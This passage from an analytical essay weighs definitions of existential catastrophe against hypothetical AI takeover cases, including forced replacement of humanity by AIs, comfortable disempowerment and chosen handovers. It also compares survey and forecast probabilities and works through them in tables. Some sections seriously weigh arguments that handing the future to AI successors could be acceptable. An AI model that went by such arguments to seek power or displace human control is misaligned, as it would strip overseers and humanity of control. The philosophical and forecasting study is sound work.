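Some readers will conclude that the definition is wrong because it doesn't count forced replacement as an existential catastrophe. Its defenders can reply that "genocide" and "human extinction" already describe what happened, and that a term for the loss of the future needn't cover every terrible event. That reply is reasonable if people use the term that way, but weaker if governments treat "not an existential catastrophe" as a reason to worry less.

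Carlsmith sets the condition that people should share power with AIs knowingly. This raises the question of whether consent makes the outcome better or only makes it legitimate. Consent is evidence about what the AIs are like, but the civilisations in the two test cases are identical by assumption, so this evidence can't make one better than the other.

Someone could instead hold that how a civilisation began affects its value, for example that every later century is worse because the first AIs were murderers. For forced replacement to lose more than half of the future's value, though, this effect would have to be enormous. Many countries occupy land that somebody took by force. Most people think the conquests were wrong, but hardly anyone thinks they make the lives of today's inhabitants half as valuable.

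So in these cases consent mostly affects legitimacy. It still matters a great deal, because people can have a right to refuse even a change that would improve the world. A surgeon who operates on patients against their will wrongs them even if they recover.

Kulveit doubts that a near-term handover could be legitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects that anyone trying to replace humanity would need force or trickery. He adds that people alive now have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all the humans who might otherwise live. This would rule out even a handover that everyone alive supported. However, if merely possible humans have a claim to exist, merely possible AIs may have one too, and permanently refusing a handover would also be choosing on their behalf.

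It also matters who would choose the successors. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards utilitarianism, and warns that they might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs. If a few thousand employees made that choice, it would be strange to say that humanity had chosen the AIs as its heirs. Even a majority vote may not be enough when the minority would lose everything.

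Since a handover may be impossible to reverse, there is a good case for waiting. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of a thousand years loses about a millionth of it. If reflection during the delay made a worthless successor even one percentage point less likely, the expected gain would be 10,000 times the loss. Kulveit similarly argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a handover after such reflection would be very different from one now.

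The calculation assumes that waiting is safe, but a war during the delay could destroy far more than a millionth of the future's value. Barnett objects that delaying advanced AI could also deprive people alive today of large benefits, including longer lives. Bentham's Bulldog worries that measures to prevent an early handover could reduce the chance that a handover ever happens. These are reasons to keep the delay short and revisit the decision, but they don't show that people know enough to decide now.

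### The comparison with human descendants

People alive today will lose control of the future even if nobody ever builds an advanced AI, because they will die and their descendants will take over. Robin Hanson thinks people apply a double standard here. Most people calmly accept that they won't control the values of their distant descendants or win every conflict with them, but people want a guarantee that AIs' values will never change or that humans will always win. Hanson regards AIs as our descendants too, and thinks we should be as indulgent towards them as towards any others.

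A pure agent-based definition does not count ordinary descent as a catastrophe, since future humans are human. But it is hard to explain why being human should be what matters. One possible reason is that *we* should stay in control, but everyone alive today will have died in little more than a century. Another is that our values should continue to govern, but human descendants may not preserve them either. If each generation kept 99% of the previous generation's values, half of today's values would remain after 69 generations, or about 2,000 years, and almost none would remain after 1,000 generations.

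Bentham's Bulldog uses this kind of drift to argue that a handover introduces no new danger. The only way to stop values from changing is to lock them in, and few people today would want to live under values locked in by ancient Egypt. If values will change anyway, it may be better to guide the change by careful reflection than to let the values that spread most easily take over.

One reply to Hanson is that people inherit similar brains and grow up needing other people, which probably limits how far their values can drift. Human values vary, but not so much that anyone grows up caring only about making paperclips. Another reply is that we know human descendants will be conscious. A third is that human generations overlap for decades, so the old can argue with the young and teach them, while AIs might change their values within months and have no need to listen to humans.

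Hanson's appeal to parental feeling is weaker. People presumably evolved to be indulgent towards their children because children carry their genes, which AIs don't. But parents love adopted children just as much, so shared genes can't be essential. Kulveit quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children", and the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who compares guiding AI to raising a child. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much of our character the AIs inherit.

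These replies depend on consciousness, a limited range of values, and gradual change that people can influence, rather than on being human in itself. Some AI successors might meet all three conditions, and some distant human descendants might not after enough genetic engineering. A defender of human control who relies on these replies should therefore accept some AI successors and reject some human ones. The version of the definition that allows chosen heirs can include those AIs, but it needs a further condition to exclude those humans.

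Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks what "us" means in claims that AI may kill us all, and why it couldn't include superintelligent AI systems. If the group that has to stay in control included them, a peaceful handover from humans to AIs would only move power within the group, so the definition would not count it as an existential catastrophe. It also would not count a forced replacement in which the AIs killed every human being, because "we" would still be in control.

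## Moral disagreement, measurement and forecasts

A definition of existential catastrophe that needs no moral judgement to apply would help people who will never agree about AI successors but still have to share research budgets, surveys and laws. In Greaves's terms, such a definition would be purely descriptive, like one based on premature extinction, whereas one based on lost expected value is evaluative. A definition based on potential could be either, although the ways of measuring potential that Greaves finds plausible all involve value.

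Cotton-Barratt and Ord told Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, and she considers two. The first is that it might make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage explicit talk of values. Greaves doubts this because she thinks the term can stay evaluative while scientists study particular events separately. For example, a political scientist can work out how an AI-backed regime might become permanent without judging how bad that would be. The second is that it might help people who disagree about values. Greaves doubts this too because, as an earlier section described, she thinks a descriptive definition only changes what people disagree about.

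Her first answer works well for research but less well for a survey, which has to describe the event in words all respondents will understand the same way, or for a law, which needs a test a court can apply.

Greaves also describes a method she calls "going descriptive". You start with an evaluative definition and replace or supplement its evaluative language with a description that you believe picks out the important cases. Someone with different moral or factual beliefs may think your description picks out the wrong cases.

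Someone might accept Carlsmith's premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and also think little else threatens the future. They could then adopt an agent-based definition, replacing "loss of most of the future's value" with "permanent loss of human control", and hardly notice the difference. Matthew Barnett, who thinks AIs might create about as much value as humans would, would consider the two definitions to be about different things.

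Greaves says that making a definition more descriptive often narrows it. This is true if a descriptive condition is added to the original one, so that an event must involve both lost value and lost control. But replacing lost value with lost control also adds cases, such as flourishing AIs taking over by force.

### Whose values "value" refers to

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a book chapter based on their 2021 paper, Cremer and Kemp object that the usual definitions build in one small group's values. They call this group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, the view that enhanced "posthuman" ways of living are valuable, with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

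Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is Bostrom's 2013 account of existential risks, which treats failure to reach and keep "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as the core of an existential catastrophe. By that standard, people who lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would people who all died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this equivalence strange. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral views that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view may be true, but think it is risky for a field that speaks for all of humanity to depend on one.

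Defenders can reply that Ord's definition and the expected-value definition leave open what counts as "potential" and "value". Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what humanity's potential is.

Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord writes admiringly and at length about settling space in the last chapter of his book, and that he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. This is evidence about Ord's own values, but people who don't share them can still use his definition. Cremer and Kemp also think that abstract wording can hide values. Bostrom's commitments are at least easy to find and reject.

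A more serious difficulty is that people can't know what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is, yet the Long Reflection comes only after they have dealt with the threats. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out many good futures on any view. So people can start with the dangers they agree on, but they still won't know whether to treat permanent technological stagnation as one.

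Reducing risk can also require a choice between values. Bostrom has argued that preventing some catastrophes might take extremely intrusive surveillance and policing. Someone who mainly fears a permanent police state would see those measures as a risk in themselves, and a neutral definition of "potential" will not resolve that disagreement.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that others could repeat, because they don't specify how much value must be lost or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves's formula fills some of these gaps with a threshold and a benchmark, but two careful analysts could still apply it to the same takeover and reach opposite conclusions.

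Leaving "value" open also doesn't accommodate every moral view. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp mention, argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it prevents billions of people from existing. Greaves's formula compares every loss with an immediate and *painless* extinction, which might not be very bad on this view. So the formula allows different views of what makes a future good, but it still relies on the assumption that losing the future is most of what is bad about extinction.

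Cremer and Kemp propose studying the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society separately from the probability of extinction and of global catastrophes. This would prevent some confusion. They note that journalists keep reporting Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. But nobody studying extinction or mass death would have to estimate the probability of a permanent dictatorship, since it might kill few people. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting by listing the dystopias that most moral views would reject.

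### Who is entitled to control

An agent-based definition still requires a moral judgement about whose control matters, even though whether the army takes orders from people or from machines is a factual question. Whether left-handed people have permanently lost control of the future is also a factual question, but nobody would define existential catastrophe that way. Anyone who thinks the definition should refer to humans instead presumably believes either that humans would use control well, which makes losing it a sign of lost value, or that humans are entitled to it.

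The details of a control-based definition also involve moral judgements. Requiring nearly all humans, rather than just a few, to keep a share of control probably reflects a view about fairness, and allowing control to pass to chosen heirs requires a view about valid consent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that classifying disempowerment as existential involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

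People with different values may find it easier to agree on who should have control than on what makes a future good. But one reason to distrust such an agreement is that only humans negotiate treaties and answer surveys today, so animals and any future AIs that are moral patients have no say in it.

### What surveys and forecasters have asked

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

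| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% |

Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Mentioning control may have made the danger easier to imagine. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group keeps several versions of some questions because it found that framing affects answers.

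The definition in these questions is partly agent-based, but "similarly" makes it ambiguous. Disempowerment could be as severe as extinction because it is as complete or because it is as bad. Comfortable disempowerment would count on the first reading but perhaps not on the second. We can't tell from a respondent's 5% which reading they had in mind.

Another question in the same survey was closer to a value-based definition. It asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The 2,704 people who answered in 2023 gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Because answers to the two questions were similar, Grace and colleagues infer that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined may have involved extinction or severe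 disempowerment. That is plausible, but the mean for the first version of the other question was 16.2%, and similar totals wouldn't prove that people had the same futures in mind.

These figures predate today's AI systems, but the wording is still used. Kauk put it to AI models in 2026, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the question slightly, so this doesn't show that opinion in general has shifted. Summaries can also leave out part of the wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the survey's mean for the next 100 years as a 14.4% "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment.

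Other exercises use definitions that are easier to check. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held an eight-week discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below 1 million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. At the end of the discussion, the worried group's median probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

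This definition is descriptive rather than value-based or agent-based. The researchers wanted something closer to Ord's definition but couldn't find a satisfactory test for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. As a result, their definition misses many AI takeovers. If AIs seized the world, built an enormous economy and let 10 million people live, the event wouldn't count.

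The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate question, much closer to an agent-based definition, about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If these dates mean that displacement is as likely as not by then, the typical worried participant gave displacement by 2045 about a 50% chance, but catastrophe by 2100 only 20%. The two medians may come from different participants, and the question may count people freely choosing to follow AI advice as displacement. Still, the gap suggests that many participants didn't think displacement would necessarily bring extinction or collapse.

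The two groups also disagreed much less about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low self-reported wellbeing. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. This set is closer to a value-based definition because it takes into account how well people's lives go, although it covers only humans and doesn't require the harm to be permanent.

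The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026. Here a catastrophe means the death of over a tenth of everyone alive within five years. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030.

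This definition is also purely descriptive, but it measures deaths rather than permanent loss. A pandemic that killed a billion people would count even if humanity recovered completely. The survey asked separately about authoritarian government, and assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two. That question is about control among humans, but temporary regimes would also count.

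A 2026 survey of national security professionals shows how easily loss of control and harm can be treated as one risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half thought the risk of humans losing control over AI and causing a potential catastrophe was at or above the level they considered acceptable. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports 61%, apparently for the same question, but describes the event as an "AI-induced catastrophe" and doesn't mention control. Respondents were comparing the risk with their own thresholds, which might be 1% for one person and 20% for another, so neither result is a probability of catastrophe.

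The table below applies three of these definitions to six of the test cases, assuming that each event happens before 2100 and that AI causes or enables it.

| | Grace and colleagues: extinction or severe disempowerment | Rosenberg and colleagues: extinction or collapse | Forecasting Research Institute: over 10% die in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent AI takeover** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the killing is fast |
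| **Comfortable disempowerment** | Depends on "severe" | No | No |
| **Permanent human dictatorship** | Unclear, since some humans rule | Only if population or output collapses | Only if it kills enough people |
| **Poor values fixed by free choice** | Probably not | No | No |
| **Forced replacement by flourishing AIs** | Yes | Yes, if few or no humans remain | Yes, if the killing is fast |
| **Chosen handover to flourishing AIs** | Yes, if read literally | Yes, once humans die out | No |

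None of the three clearly covers a free society that wastes its future. For someone who defines existential catastrophe by lost value, the published figures therefore leave out one of the main ways things could go wrong.

### Converting one figure into the other

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that humans permanently lose control. If they do, there is an 80% chance that most of the future's value is lost. If they don't, there is still a 10% chance of that. The agent-based risk is 20%, and the value-based risk is

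0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%.

| | Most value survives | Most value is lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep control** | 72% | 8% |
| **Humans lose control** | 4% | 16% |

The totals differ by only 4 percentage points, but the definitions classify 12% of futures differently: the 8% in which humans keep control and waste the future, and the 4% in which they lose control and it goes well. Losses of value below the threshold don't appear in the table.

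The two totals aren't enough to work out how often the definitions differ. They differ on only 4% of futures if value is lost in every future in which humans lose control, but on 44% if the two outcomes never occur together. A forecaster would also have to give the two conditional probabilities, which none of the surveys described above asked for.

The choice of definition also affects which projects look worthwhile. Suppose a funder can pay for one of three:

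| Project | Agent-based risk | Value-based risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% |
| Halve the chance that humans lose control | 10% | 17% |
| Halve the chance that losing control destroys most value | 20% | 16% |
| Halve the chance that humans waste the future while in control | 20% | 20% |

Only the first project reduces existential risk under an agent-based definition, while all three do under a value-based one, with the second slightly better than the first. A funder who cared only about human control would therefore have no reason to try to give AI systems better values, unless doing so also made a takeover less likely.

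### Reporting several endpoints

Forecasters could avoid choosing one definition by giving separate probabilities for several outcomes, such as extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, the three endpoints in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Readers could then decide how much weight to give each outcome. Separate probabilities also make arguments easier to check, because evidence that AI could wreck the economy isn't evidence that it could kill everyone.

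The drawback of separate forecasts is that readers can't simply add them. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 5%, irreversible collapse at 3% and permanent loss of influence at 15%. The chance of at least one is between 15% and 23%, depending on how much they overlap. If extinction always counts as a loss of influence, the range narrows to between 15% and 18%. According to the paper, multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint generally gives the wrong answer, because the endpoints can share causes.

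It also recommends estimating smaller quantities that researchers can measure, such as how often people detect dangerous AI behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. These estimates can improve a forecast of whether humans will lose control, but they help little in predicting how good the future would be afterwards.

None of the three endpoints measures value directly. The paper counts human extinction as existential on the assumption that no successor preserves humanity's prospects, and accepts that dropping this assumption would mean revising the classification. Under the current classification, "extinction" covers both a flourishing AI civilisation that replaces humanity and a lifeless planet. A society that stays free and capable but wastes its future reaches none of the endpoints.

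Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Levels of Doom* separates extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a future that is truly good for humanity. Nesov observes that some people hear "disempowerment" and assume everyone dies, while others think it sounds fine, since they already feel powerless and reasonably content. People who use "doom" for both extinction and disempowerment can then argue without noticing that they mean different things. For example, the objection that AIs would care enough about people to keep some of them alive is a good answer to a prediction of extinction, but not to someone who considers disempowerment nearly as bad.

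Including eutopia is useful because it shows how much people might lose even if they survive in comfort. But Nesov's version requires that humans have the resources and freedom to become "transhuman" if they wish, with no fixed limit on how much they can matter in the long run. Cremer and Kemp would recognise this as transhumanism, and someone who wanted a quiet agricultural world might not call it eutopia. A human dictatorship also doesn't obviously fit any of the three levels, nor does a future in which AIs flourish after humans have gone.

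The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, lists extinction, disempowerment and AI-enabled dictatorship separately, whereas Nesov's levels have no place for dictatorship. It combines both kinds of definition by counting disempowerment as a catastrophe only if it makes the future "substantially worse" than if humanity had stayed in control. In the illustration, the disempowerment item would cover the 16% of futures in which humans lose both control and most of the value, plus any others in which losing control does smaller but still substantial damage. A forecast for this item would leave out disempowerment that turns out well, so people who object to any loss of human control would need a separate forecast that counts all disempowerment.
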